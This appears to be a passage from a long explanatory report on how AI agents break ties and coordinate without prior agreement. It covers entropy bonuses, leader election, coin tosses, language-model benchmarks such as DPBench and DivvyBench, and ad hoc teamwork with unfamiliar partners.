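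In the cat-and-dog game, for example, suppose again that showing Bob the animal subtracts 3 points, and that Bob, like Alice, can earn 1 point by ending the game. When Bob sees the light on, he must assume that Alice chose that signal at random, so it tells him nothing about the animal. Guessing would earn 0 on average, so he ends the game for 1. Alice can anticipate this, so she does better by showing him the animal, which earns 7.

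Developers can repeat the process, using π₁ as the reference policy for π₂, and so on. At each level, agents can infer more from their partner's actions, but only what follows from the previous level's policy.

The method needs a simulator to generate fictitious continuations of play, as Chirra and colleagues point out, and it takes a lot of computation. Forkel and colleagues report that one six-level training run for two-player Hanabi took more than 240 hours on one graphics processor. The method also concerns the meaning of past actions, so it doesn't help when two agents must choose between identical levers at the same time, before either has acted.

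### Rewarding unpredictable play

Forkel and colleagues found a simpler method that needs neither a list of symmetries nor a reference policy. Many training algorithms already include a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an agent's choices are. If pᵢ is the probability that the agent takes action i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is 0 when the agent is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. A coefficient α sets the size of the bonus.

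They prove that every cooperative problem of the kind they study has a threshold for α above which training leads to the same policy from any starting point. That policy must respect every symmetry of the problem, because otherwise relabelling it would produce a second end point for training, contradicting the theorem.

The threshold follows from the payoffs in the robot example. Matching on action 1 or action 2 earns 2, mismatching between them loses 2, and any pair that includes action 3 earns 1. Suppose each agent takes actions 1 and 2 with probability a each. If both agents shift slightly, to probability a + ε for action 1 and a − ε for action 2, their average reward rises by 8ε², which is how self-play comes to favour one action. But each agent's entropy falls by about ε²/a, which lowers the pair's combined entropy bonus by 2αε²/a. The shift therefore increases reward plus bonus only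 if α is below 4a.

Since a also depends on α, solving for both together gives a threshold of about 1.1. Forkel and colleagues found a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2 in their experiments. At the threshold, each agent takes action 3 about 45% of the time, and the pair earns about 0.7. After training, the developer can remove the remaining randomness by making each agent always take its most likely action. Both then take action 3 and earn 1.

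The proof covers an idealised form of training that stores a separate number for every action in every situation and follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. Forkel and colleagues originally claimed the result for noisy, finite steps too, but withdrew that claim after finding a mistake in its proof. They still believe it is true.

The method works very well in Hanabi. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the two-player cross-play score by 9 points and lowered the self-play score by only 0.03. The same change raised cross-play from 3.57 to 24.28 with three players and from 0.31 to 24.10 with four. Agents trained with different values of α were also almost perfectly compatible if both values were high and close together, so developers would not have to agree on an exact value.

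The theorem guarantees that agents will be compatible, but not that they will score well. In the cat-and-dog game, suppose showing Bob the animal deducts 8 points instead of 3. Showing it then earns 2 points if Bob guesses correctly, while ending the game earns 1. A strong entropy bonus makes Bob guess wrong some of the time, even after seeing the animal. If he always makes a guess, he must be right more than 95% of the time for showing the animal to be worthwhile, compared with 70% when it deducts 3. Forkel and colleagues found that when the entropy bonus was above the threshold, Alice learned to end the game instead. By the reasoning in the previous section, off-belief learning would still lead her to show the animal.

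The same weakness appears on a larger scale in Yokai. Forkel and colleagues could close the gap between self-play and cross-play only by raising α so high that the agents no longer learned to play effectively. The table compares two-player Hanabi results from Hu and colleagues' original other-play experiments and from Forkel and colleagues with the scores Chirra and colleagues list for nine-card Yokai with perfect memory.

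| Method | What developers must agree on | Hanabi cross-play | Yokai cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | The problem's symmetries | 22.07 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief learning | A reference policy and number of levels | 24.30 | 2.8 |
| Strong entropy bonus | A similar bonus strength | 24.45 | 4.1 |

The entropy method also shows how hard it is to separate an idea from its details, because two developers who both agreed to "reward unpredictable play" could get opposite results. The bonus in the theorem rewards unpredictability only at the current decision. A well-known alternative treats future entropy as part of the reward, so agents also seek out situations where they can act unpredictably later. Forkel and colleagues extended the payoff table with a second round, in which each agent can choose among ten worthless actions, but only if the agents earn 2 in the first. Under the alternative,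 that free choice gives agents an extra reason to settle on action 1 or action 2, and a larger bonus strengthens that reason.

### Letting agents see each other's attention

All of these methods discourage arbitrary choices, but agents sometimes have to make one. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* illustrates this with a game in which two agents must pick the same card out of five. They have seven steps to prepare, then each chooses privately. During training, each agent sees the colours and positions in a different random arrangement. Other-play agents matched about one time in five, no better than chance, even with their own training partners. Adding an entropy bonus did not raise cross-play above chance at any strength tested.

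The paper's method, MATE, adds a signal that agents can use during the game. Each agent's neural network produces an attention map, which shows how much weight it gives to each part of the image. At every step, the agent receives its partner's previous map, translated into its own arrangement of the cards. Training rewards it for attending to the objects that its partner will attend to next. The two agents gradually focus on the same card and then choose it. Agents chose the same card in about 82% of games with partners from other training runs, and in 87% with partners from their own run.

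The researchers removed one part of the method at a time. Without random relabelling, agents learned a fixed code that worked perfectly with their own partners but no better than chance with others. Without the reward for attending to the same objects, they stayed at chance even though they could still see each other's maps. Without those maps, they did no better than with other-play alone.

MATE also helped in richer settings, though by less. On one Overcooked V2 layout, it scored 132 across runs, compared with 117 for other-play and 104 for ordinary self-play. The two cooks' fields of view overlapped for only about 262 of the 400 steps, so for the rest they had no shared area in which to follow each other's attention.

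Developers who used MATE would have to agree on an interface as well as a training method. Each agent would have to reveal part of its internal processing in a format that lets its partner tell which object it refers to. That common frame of reference serves the same purpose as a label. The agents in these experiments also shared one network design, and training required a program that could detect the relevant objects.

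### Would rival firms adopt the same method?

Competing firms may not agree on a training method. They may want to keep their methods secret, and they choose them for many reasons besides coordination with other firms' products. Research on shared methods mostly does not address this case. Wolski and colleagues, for instance, tested different implementations of other-play but assumed that all developers had agreed to use it.

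If the firms' agents share a goal, a firm has little reason to abandon a working method once the others have adopted it. But the firms must first agree on one, and choosing among several equally good ranking networks creates another tie, this time between firms. Firms can break this tie much more easily than their agents could, because their engineers can talk to each other and one decision can cover many later encounters. The options also differ in training time. A two-player Hanabi run with a strong entropy bonus took more than 40 hours, while six-level off-belief learning took more than 240 hours on the same kind of processor.

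It is less clear how detailed the agreement would have to be. Wolski and colleagues found that differences in code made no measurable difference to other-play in Yokai, but small design choices can matter elsewhere. On the Overcooked V2 layout used to test MATE, other-play had a cross-play score of 47 in earlier research and 117 in the MATE paper. The paper attributes the improvement to showing each agent a view centred on itself, rather than placing that view on a fixed map of the kitchen. With the fixed map, agents formed conventions about particular positions, which the list of symmetries did not cover.

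Firms might be able to agree on a goal without agreeing on a method. Chirra and colleagues gave language models from OpenAI and Anthropic the rules of a game and asked them to write programs that would coordinate well with independently written ones. The researchers suggested no strategies for Overcooked V2 or Yokai, and the models received feedback only from games between copies of their own programs. In every tested setting of those two games, programs by different models scored higher together than the best earlier method had scored across its own training runs.

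The stated goal affected how well the programs coordinated. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for the highest possible self-play score on Overcooked V2, the more capable models wrote programs that lost more points with partners from other runs. Chirra and colleagues also acknowledge that common knowledge from the models' initial training may have helped coordination, so firms whose models learned from similar text may already share more than they have agreed on.

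## Can agents break a tie by chance, repeated attempts or messages?

Trying again does not help two identical robots at the narrow gap if they run the same deterministic program and see the same things. They back out for the same number of seconds and enter together again. Messages do not help either, because whenever one robot sends "you go first", the other sends it at the same moment.

Computer scientists know this difficulty from leader election, where a network of identical processors must end up with exactly one leader. Leader election is a splitting problem, and solving it makes other splitting problems easier because the leader can assign the remaining roles. In 1980, Dana Angluin proved that identical deterministic processors without names cannot always elect a leader.

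The chapter *Leader Election* proves that processors in a ring cannot elect a single leader if they work in step, start in the same state and do the same computation in each round. They send and receive the same messages, so they all finish each round in the same state. If one ever becomes leader, the others do too. More rounds, longer messages or a cleverer program would make no difference.

Angluin's result also covers other networks. *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks Characterizations* explains that the problem arises when each processor's immediate surroundings look the same as they would in some smaller network. For example, a ring of four looks like a ring of two, so each processor has a double on the opposite side. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, describe how the doubles stay in the same state and reach the same conclusion. In a star-shaped network,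 by contrast, the central processor has more neighbours than any other, so a program can make it the leader.

Processors can also break a tie if each has a different number, since the one with the highest number can lead. Commercial AI agents usually have an identifier, such as a serial number or a network address, but it breaks a tie only if the agents can see each other's identifiers and their developers have chosen the same rule for using them.

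### How long a coin toss takes

Itai and Rodeh kept the processors identical but gave each one an independent source of random numbers. Similarly, the two robots could each toss a coin in every round and enter the gap on heads. Exactly one robot enters in two of the four equally likely outcomes, so each round succeeds with probability 1/2. The robots need two rounds on average, and the probability that they fail ten rounds in a row is (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024, or about one in a thousand.

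In a larger group, each processor still in the running becomes a candidate with probability 1/a, where a is the number still in the running. A single candidate becomes the leader. If there are several, only they continue to the next phase, and if there are none, the same processors try again. Two processors need 2 phases on average and three need about 2.17, and the average levels off at about 2.44 for very large rings. But each phase takes longer in a larger ring, because every candidate sends a token around the ring so that the others can count the candidates.

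The processors must know the size of the ring to tell when the count is complete. Itai and Rodeh show that unless the processors already know the size to within a factor of two, no method of calculating it can both be certain to stop and keep the chance of error below a fixed limit. Agents may face the same difficulty in an open system, where others can join or leave.

A biased coin is sometimes better than a fair one. If each robot enters with probability p in each round, a round succeeds with probability 2p(1 − p), and the robots collide an average of p/(2(1 − p)) times before they succeed. Lowering p from 1/2 to 1/3 raises the average wait from 2 rounds to 2.25 but halves the average number of collisions, from 0.5 to 0.25.

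A fair coin also lets a developer guarantee an average wait of two rounds without knowing anything about the other developer's robot. If one robot enters with probability 1/2 and the other with probability q, exactly one enters with probability ½(1 − q) + ½q = 1/2. This holds for any q, even if the other robot always enters. The fair coin gives the same guarantee when two agents must match on one of two options.

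This guarantee requires the coin to be independent of the partner's choices. Two copies that generate their random numbers from the same seed will get the same result on every toss. The agents also need to find out whether a toss has worked. Robots at a gap can see this, but agents that choose roles at a distance may not be able to. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) considers anonymous agents, such as copies of one AI model started from the same prompt, that draw private random identifiers. Two agents may draw the same identifier, and they can discover this only by communicating. If 20 agents each draw from a million identifiers, the chance that at least two match is about one in 5,000. Even when all the identifiers differ, the agents still need a common rule such as "the highest number goes first".

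### How past attempts supply labels

Matching by chance alone is slow when there are many options. Suppose two agents face the ten equal levers again, but this time they can keep trying, and after each round they see which lever the other pulled. If both pick at random from all ten every round, they need ten rounds on average to match.

Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, showed how players can use precedents as focal points. Even a failed round is useful, because the two levers that the agents have just pulled now differ from the other eight. If both agents choose only between those two from then on, each further round succeeds with probability 1/2. The average number of rounds falls to

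1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × (1 + 2) = 2.8.

For n levers, the same rule takes 3 − 2/n rounds on average, so even a thousand levers take less than three.

With three levers, the agents can do better still. If they pull different levers in the first round, one lever remains untouched, and both can pull it in the second. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, agree that this is the only optimal strategy, so each agent can work it out alone. With five levers, a mismatch leaves three untouched, and the agents can coordinate sooner by choosing among those than between the two already tried. They match with probability 1/3, and if they fail again, one untouched lever is left for both to pull.

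| Equal levers | Average rounds when drawing afresh | Average rounds when using past play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.8 |

Past play gives the agents the shared labels they lacked. "The lever you pulled" and "the lever nobody has touched" refer to the same levers for both, even if the agents number them differently. This works only if each agent can see what the other did and recognise the same lever later.

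Goyal and Janssen object that the agents still need a convention for what to do after they match. With two levers, Haller and Crawford allow the agents either to stay on the lever that matched or to alternate between the two. Treutlein and colleagues later found the same tie in other-play.

The objection extends to learning in general, because any finite record of play fits infinitely many rules. Goyal and Janssen discuss a theorem under which, roughly, rational agents eventually learn to predict each other if each agent's initial beliefs allow for what the other actually does. In one of their examples, an agent's initial beliefs rule out its partner pulling the same lever forever. However often the partner pulls that lever, the agent expects a switch next time, and the two never match. Goyal and Janssen conclude that some conventions must already exist for others to emerge.

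Experience can make coordination likely but not certain, because no run of successes proves that the agents will always agree. If one agent's rule is to repeat its last choice and the other's is to alternate, the next round exposes the clash. Each agent can then toss a coin to pick one of the two rules, and they will pick the same rule half the time. They can treat any later clash as another tie and resolve it the same way.

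### Can language models toss a coin?

All these calculations assume that an agent can choose at random. Language models usually generate text with some random sampling, but this does not make them good at choosing randomly between options. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. When the prompt asked them to pick at random between two equally good options, they always gave the same answer or chose based on the options' labels.

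The models did no better with unequal odds. Wang described a rule that sets the probability of each option, and every model always chose the more likely option, even when it had calculated the probability correctly. In one reply, the explanation was that the model had no random number generator. When an outside program supplied a random number, the models' choices matched the stated probabilities.

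Wang then gave the models a "die", a tool that picks an option at random using weights the model sets. One test resembled the hospital corridor. Twelve agents, six in each direction, moved around a circular track with three lanes. Each agent was a separate query to the same model, with no memory or messages, and saw only the cells near it. Two agents that met head-on could pass only if their moves didn't clash.

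When the two agents in a meeting saw different surroundings, GPT-6.2 Astra got past in the same round about a fifth of the time without the die and about half the time with it. Without the die, when it was stuck and nothing around it had changed, it gave a different answer only about one time in twenty. With the die, the average number of blocked agents fell from about three to less than one and a half. The model mostly used the die where it was needed, rolling for about half or more of its moves in head-on meetings and almost never when the lane ahead was clear.

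Without the die, Claude Opus 5.5 already varied its answers and got past about half the time. Its agents formed one-way lanes with or without the die, but the die delayed this from round 62 to round 76 in one setting and from round 49 to round 72 in another. Extra randomness can therefore slow agents down if their choices already differ. With only eight runs in all, the exact delays may not hold in general.

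In Wang's other test, access to a die was not enough. Each of 81 agents on a grid chose one of three roles and tried to differ from its six neighbours. Such a group can get stuck when some neighbours still clash but no agent can reduce its own clashes by changing role, so an agent has to accept an extra clash for a while. Only Claude Opus 5.5 regularly rolled the die in that situation, and it eliminated all clashes in both of its runs, after 22 and 34 rounds. The other three models still had between 17 and 22 clashes after 40 rounds.

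Agents can also use their own history to escape a loop. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) placed language models in rings of 3, 5 or 11 and had each choose one of two colours, trying to differ from its neighbours. In an odd ring, at least one pair of neighbours must clash. If all the agents start with the same colour and all switch, they clash as badly as before. On a scale from 0 (no improvement) to 100 (the best possible result throughout), OpenAI's o3 averaged between 57.5 and 72.5, while the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano stayed below 5.

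In their private notes, several o3 agents had the idea of waiting a turn before switching. If all had adopted this rule at once, they would have waited together and then switched together. In a ring of five, the loop ended because three agents kept their colours while the others continued switching. A simple program with a 30% chance of reconsidering its colour each round scored between 75 and 83, higher than o3 in every ring.

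In a smaller trial, one GPT-5.1 agent proposed a different solution based on the numbers that the prompt gave every agent. The agent with the smallest number would switch. This breaks the tie without randomness, but only if the neighbours follow the same rule.

### Why one round of messages is not enough

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested messages between agents using the dining philosophers problem, which computer scientists have used since the 1960s to study deadlock. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, every fork is taken and nobody can eat.

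In each episode, all five philosophers were copies of the same language model. When they acted at once and could not communicate, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 76.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. A program that chose its actions at random deadlocked in 13.3%. With 20 to 30 episodes per agent, the difference between the program and GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. The program also served fewer meals per step than GPT-5.2 (0.30 compared with 0.45), because many random actions achieve nothing.

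Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Change | Episodes with deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Instruction to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
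| Instruction to wait sometimes before acting | 0% | 0.28 |
| Rule: even numbers take the right fork first, odd numbers the left | 0% | 0.73 |

One round of messages hardly helps because all the philosophers send their messages at the same time. If each announces that it will take the left fork, they all learn that there is a problem, but none learns who should change. Further rounds let them respond to each other's plans and settle on different actions, but with three rounds, their actions matched their announcements only 76.2% of the time.

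Angluin's result implies that extra rounds alone cannot help, because identical deterministic philosophers would send identical messages forever. The philosophers in Hasan and BusiReddyGari's experiment had names, and the models ran at their providers' default sampling settings, so their messages could differ. The agents could then use those differences in later rounds. The experiment does not show how much each source of difference contributed, and it tested three rounds only with Gemini.

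Memory made no detectable difference, although past play is useful in the lever game. The philosophers could remember recent steps but had no common rule for using them to decide who should give way. Under the even-odd rule, each philosopher's number determined what it should do. This worked without messages or randomness and produced the most meals. Three rounds of messages also prevented deadlock, but needed four to five times as many calls to the model.

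Taking turns solved the problem for Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Llama, because the schedule determined who went first. But Claude Opus 4.5 still deadlocked in 60% of episodes, and Grok 4.1 in 25%. Claude used about 36% of its actions to wait, so its philosophers often kept waiting until time ran out.

### When a role helps

Messages may be unavailable or too slow, so developers often give agents roles instead. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether roles are enough. In its environment, DivvyBench, two agents have ten steps to collect eight targets. In the splitting version, an agent collects a target only if the other does not choose it in the same step. In the matching version, both must choose the same target at the same time. A mixed version contains both kinds of target.

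Yuan and colleagues first derive a limit for agents with no role to distinguish them. Suppose both choose independently from the same probability distribution, with probability pₖ for target k. They collide with probability Σ pₖ², which is lowest when all targets are equally likely. With K targets, the chance of choosing different ones is therefore at most 1 − 1/K. For the first step of DivvyBench this is 7/8. Since the agents take two targets whenever they succeed, the chance of finishing in the minimum of four steps is at most

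7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27.

Having ten steps makes this limit less severe. If the agents chose uniformly at random among the remaining targets, they would finish within those steps about 98% of the time. But the same strategy would fail badly in the matching version, where they would need 36 steps on average. Choosing at random is therefore a good strategy only if the agents recognise that they need to split up rather than match.

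Assigning roles does not break a tie by itself. In one experiment, Yuan and colleagues named one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" and turned off random sampling. The pair never finished the splitting version of the task. Each agent knew its role but had no rule for which targets a leader should take, so both kept choosing the same ones.

Yuan and colleagues propose Theory of Scene, a set of instructions for turning a role into a division of work. Each agent first decides whether the task requires splitting the targets, matching or taking turns. It then puts the targets in an order that the other agent can also derive, such as list order or alphabetical order. Both agents take the first target when matching, and each takes its role's share when splitting.

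The instructions work only if the agents differ in some way. With random sampling turned off and identical descriptions, pairs using Theory of Scene finished the splitting version in 0.7% of episodes. This rose to 92.7% when Yuan and colleagues named the agents "A0" and "A1", and to 100% with "Leader" and "Follower". At the highest random sampling setting tested, agents with identical descriptions still finished only 11.3% of episodes, compared with the 98% that uniformly random choices would achieve.

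The main comparison used copies of the model Qwen3.5-35B with leader and follower roles and some random sampling:

| Method | Splitting | Matching | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Predict the partner and respond | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Reject arbitrary conventions | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

Prediction works poorly because the partner is making the same prediction. If each agent expects the other to take the red ball, both take the blue one. In the splitting version, agents guessed their partner's next choice correctly only about 30% of the time, and seeing the partner's earlier choices did not help. The third method in the table uses Hayler and colleagues' self-check, which rejects any action that relies on a convention that could just as well be reversed. But agents in DivvyBench often have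 to make an arbitrary choice.

Yuan and colleagues also reversed the list of targets for one agent. Among pairs that chose the most useful action, each agent tended to start at the top of its own list, so success at splitting rose from 40.7% to 94.7% and success at matching fell from 96.7% to zero. Pairs using Theory of Scene still succeeded 99.3% of the time at splitting and 93.3% at matching. When these agents could no longer rely on the order of the list, they often sorted the targets by name, so they still depended on shared labels.

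### What changes when the models differ

DPBench, LoopBench and Wang's experiments all used copies of one model in each run. Different models might sometimes solve a splitting problem by accident. At the philosophers' table, for instance, if five copies of one model would deadlock because they all reach for the fork on the same side first, replacing one copy with a model that reaches for the opposite fork first could prevent the deadlock.

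Using different models is an unreliable way to break ties. Yuan and colleagues replaced one Qwen3.5-35B agent in each pair with Gemma-4-26B, a model from a different family. Pairs that chose the most useful action improved at splitting from 40.7% to 53.3%, and pairs that rejected arbitrary conventions improved from 57.3% to 86.7%. When the second agent was the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, no method's average score over the three versions rose significantly.

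Theory of Scene scored 100% on all three versions with Gemma and 96.7% to 100% with the smaller Qwen model. But both agents had the same instructions and a matching pair of roles, which two companies would have to arrange in advance.

In another test, only one agent used Theory of Scene. Its partner, a copy of the same model, chose the most useful action. The pair finished 100% of splitting episodes, 98% of matching episodes and 94% of mixed ones, but they wasted 36% of their steps in the splitting version, compared with 15% when both agents used the method. One agent with a good rule can make up for a partner without one, at least when they share a model and roles and have time to recover from collisions.

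## What can an agent do when its partner was not built to coordinate with strangers?

A hospital that buys a new delivery robot may have to run it alongside one from ten years ago, whose maker never planned for other firms' robots. If nobody can change the old robot's program, the new one has to do all the adjusting. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) defined this problem as ad hoc teamwork and asked researchers to build an agent that can work well with teammates it has never met, including ones other groups programmed years earlier.

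Their opening example is a splitting problem among people. A cyclist falls in a foreign park, and several strangers without a common language run to help. One should call an ambulance, another check the cyclist's breathing and a third look for a doctor, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training.

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions that define the field. The agent cannot arrange anything with its teammates beforehand, it cannot change how they work, and they all share a goal, although some may also have goals of their own.

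Stone and colleagues also proposed a way to compare two such agents. A tester starts with a pool of possible teammates, then draws a task and a random team that can do it reasonably well. The tester removes one member at random and has each candidate take that member's place in turn. After many draws, the candidate with the higher total score is the better teammate. The candidates may know what the pool contains, but not which teammates the tester has drawn.

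An agent's best strategy depends on its pool of possible partners. In the ten-lever game, picking at random among the nine equal levers is best with a pool of self-play agents, but pulling the lever that pays 0.9 is best with a pool of agents designed to coordinate with strangers. Treutlein and colleagues use this contrast to distinguish ad hoc teamwork, which looks for the best reply to whatever partners exist, from zero-shot coordination, which designs both partners to coordinate with strangers.

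A newcomer can earn at most 1/9 of a point on average from the self-play pool in one attempt, but it can do much better if it plays again and sees what its partner did. Guessing among the nine levers once and then copying the partner works well with both pools. Over ten rounds, this rule earns an average of 1/9 + 9, or about 9.1 points, with a partner that always pulls the same one of the nine levers, and 8.1 points with a partner that always pulls the 0.9 lever.

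### Working out what kind of partner one has

Copying is enough when one move reveals everything about a partner. Most partners reveal less, and they sometimes depart from their habits. According to Mirsky and colleagues, the usual method for such cases relies on a list of partner types. A type is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Experts can write the types by hand, or a program can learn them from records of play or produce them by training agents.

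The agent starts with a probability for each type, often the same for all. When the partner acts, the agent multiplies each type's probability by the probability that this type would have acted that way. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the partner takes action a in situation s, the new probability of type k is

P(k | a, s) = P(k) P(a | k, s) / Σⱼ P(j) P(a | j, s).

The agent then chooses the action with the highest average reward under these probabilities, and repeats the process after the partner's next action.

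Suppose a robot knows two types of partner in the hospital corridor. One keeps right 90% of the time, and the other keeps left 90% of the time. The robot considers them equally likely at first. If it sees its partner go right, the probability that the partner is a right-keeper rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If the partner goes right again at the next meeting, the probability rises to 0.81/0.82, or about 99%. If it goes left, the probability falls back to 50%.

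The robot's best choice depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs used earlier (2 if both robots follow the same rule, −2 if they follow different rules, and 1 if either slows down), keeping right is worthwhile only if the probability that the partner will also keep right is above three quarters.

| Times the partner has gone right | Probability that it is a right-keeper | Probability that it goes right next | Average payoff from keeping right |
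|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 90% | 82% | 1.28 |
| 2 | 99% | 89% | 1.56 |

The robot should therefore slow down at the first meeting, watch what its partner does, and follow the partner's habit from the second meeting on. It can't expect more than 1.6, because even a partner known to be a right-keeper goes left one time in ten.

### What can go wrong

The method can fail badly with a partner that is not on the list. Suppose the partner alternates, going right at the first meeting, left at the second, and so on. The robot slows down at the first meeting and sees its partner go right. It keeps right at the second, but the partner goes left, and the robot loses 2. Its probabilities are back at 50%, so the same thing happens again. The robot earns −0.5 per meeting on average, although it could have earned 1 by always slowing down, or 2 by alternating too.

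The calculation can't detect this because it only compares the listed types with one another. A developer can add a check on how well the best-fitting type predicts the partner's behavior. For example, if a partner follows a habit 90% of the time, the chance that it breaks the habit in five or more of ten meetings is about 1 in 600. A robot that sees that many breaks should stop relying on its list.

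The robot is also limited if the agents meet only once, because it then has only its starting probabilities to rely on. It can earn 1 in the corridor because slowing down is safe, but many ties have no safe option.

An agent may also need to wait longer before following a habit if mistakes are more harmful. If the robots lost 4 instead of 2 when they blocked each other, keeping right after one observation would earn 0.82 × 2 − 0.18 × 4 = 0.92, so the robot should slow down once more. If they lost more than 8, it should slow down every time, no matter how often it had met its partner.

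### Two agents that adapt to each other

The calculations so far assume that the partner does not change its habits in response to the robot. Suppose instead that both robots use this method, that neither can slow down, and that each tosses a coin when it considers both types equally likely. If they choose different rules at the first meeting, they block each other, and each becomes 90% sure of the other's type and so 82% sure that the other will do the same again. Both therefore switch rules and block each other again. Their probabilities return to 50%, and they toss again.

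Two such robots need three meetings on average to get past each other for the first time. If they ignored what they saw and tossed a coin every time, they would need two. A robot that adapts to a partner with a fixed rule needs only 1.5. Adapting therefore helps when only one agent does it, but is worse than tossing a coin when both do. If each robot returned to a fixed side instead of tossing a coin, the two might never get past each other.

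Stone and colleagues recognised in 2010 that adaptive teammates make even simple games hard to analyse. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues explain in *Making Friends on the Fly* that the problem can become recursive, because each agent's model of its partner has to include the partner's model of that agent.

One solution is for the agent to lead. For example, a robot that always keeps right gives an adaptive partner something stable to learn. Mirsky and colleagues describe research on agents that steer a teammate towards a good joint choice, assuming the teammate responds in the best way to what it has seen. *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) studies both leading and teaching. But exactly one agent has to lead, as in leader election, because two leaders with different rules will block each other forever and two followers will keep switching.

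Teaching can require an agent to give up reward. In a game from the 2010 paper, a teacher and a learner take turns pulling one of three levers with uncertain rewards. The teacher knows which lever gives the highest reward on average, but the learner can pull only the other two and chooses whichever has given more so far. The teacher sometimes does better by pulling one of the learner's levers, because both agents see the result and the learner may then choose better. The learner need not know that it is part of a team.

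### Playing soccer with other people's robots

Barrett and Stone tried this approach in simulated robot soccer in *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (2015). Their agent joined a team of attackers who had 50 seconds to score. The small version had two attackers against two defenders, and the full version had four against five.

The teammates came from RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition whose simulation league requires teams to release working copies of their players. Barrett and Stone used six of the top eight teams from 2013 and a publicly available team called agent2d. The developers had built these players to work only with their own teammates.

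With the method, PLASTIC-Policy, an agent first practises with each known team, learning a separate policy for each and recording how the team moved. When the agent joins an unidentified team, it compares the team's latest movement with what each known team did in the most similar recorded situation. It then updates the probability assigned to each known team and plays the policy for the most likely one.

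Barrett and Stone multiplied each type's weight by 1 − 0.1 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the observed behaviour under that type, so even a completely wrong prediction removes only a tenth of the weight. They decided against the standard update because a single wrong prediction can permanently reduce a type's probability to zero.

This caution makes learning slower. In the corridor example, one observation would raise the probability that the other robot is a right-keeper from 50% to only 52%, and reaching 90% would take about 26 consistent observations. That pace may be acceptable in soccer, where a single attack lasts up to 500 time steps, but it would be too slow for robots that meet twice a day.

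Barrett and colleagues later reported tests with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a pursuit game and seven in soccer. Independent developers had built the teams, which were not chosen to be similar. The agent still found enough similarity between old and new teammates to adapt quickly, but the method depends on such similarity. In soccer demonstrations by the Learning Agents Research Group at the University of Texas at Austin, the agent had already learned about seven types of teammate, so it may have been recognising a familiar team rather than adapting to a new one.

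### Training with a population of partners

Many researchers now train a single neural network with a varied group of partners, instead of learning a separate policy for each. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes this as a two-step process. The developer first creates a population of K partners, and then trains an agent π to achieve the highest average score with them:

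(1/K) Σₖ J(π, πₖ).

A network with memory can learn to observe its partner and adjust, without a list of partner types. Some methods still use types, but learn them. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), for example, sorts partners into clusters and trains an agent to play according to the cluster it infers its partner belongs to.

The main difficulty is creating partners that differ in ways that matter. Fictitious Co-Play uses agents from several self-play runs and adds less skilled copies saved earlier in training. Maximum-entropy training rewards partners for acting unpredictably and differently from one another. CoMeDi adds partners one at a time and penalises each new one for scoring well with the existing partner it plays best with. A new partner could avoid the penalty by deliberately playing badly with others. To prevent this, CoMeDi also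 starts some games with the old partner, lets the new one take over both roles partway through, and rewards it for doing well from there.

*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to create the partners. The model describes different styles of play in words, then writes a program for each. It also checks records of play to see whether each program behaves as described, and a second model suggests corrections. The researchers trained agents with four such partners and compared them with agents produced by other population methods.

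One of their four test games is a pure tie. Two agents move around a flat space with four equally good landmarks, and earn a reward of 2 if they meet at the same one. Each agent can see where the other is heading. Self-play produced a poor range of training partners for this game. Each agent favoured one landmark, and a population of four covered only 2.8 landmarks on average. In one of the five populations, all four agents favoured the western landmark.

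The table gives average scores with four test partners, over five training runs per method.

| Where the test partner goes | PopGen | CoMeDi | Maximum entropy | Self-play population | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The landmark nearest to itself | 1.58 | 1.46 | 1.01 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| The landmark farthest from itself | 1.60 | 1.45 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Towards the agent, then to a far landmark | 1.60 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
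| The landmark nearest to the agent | 2.00 | 1.93 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

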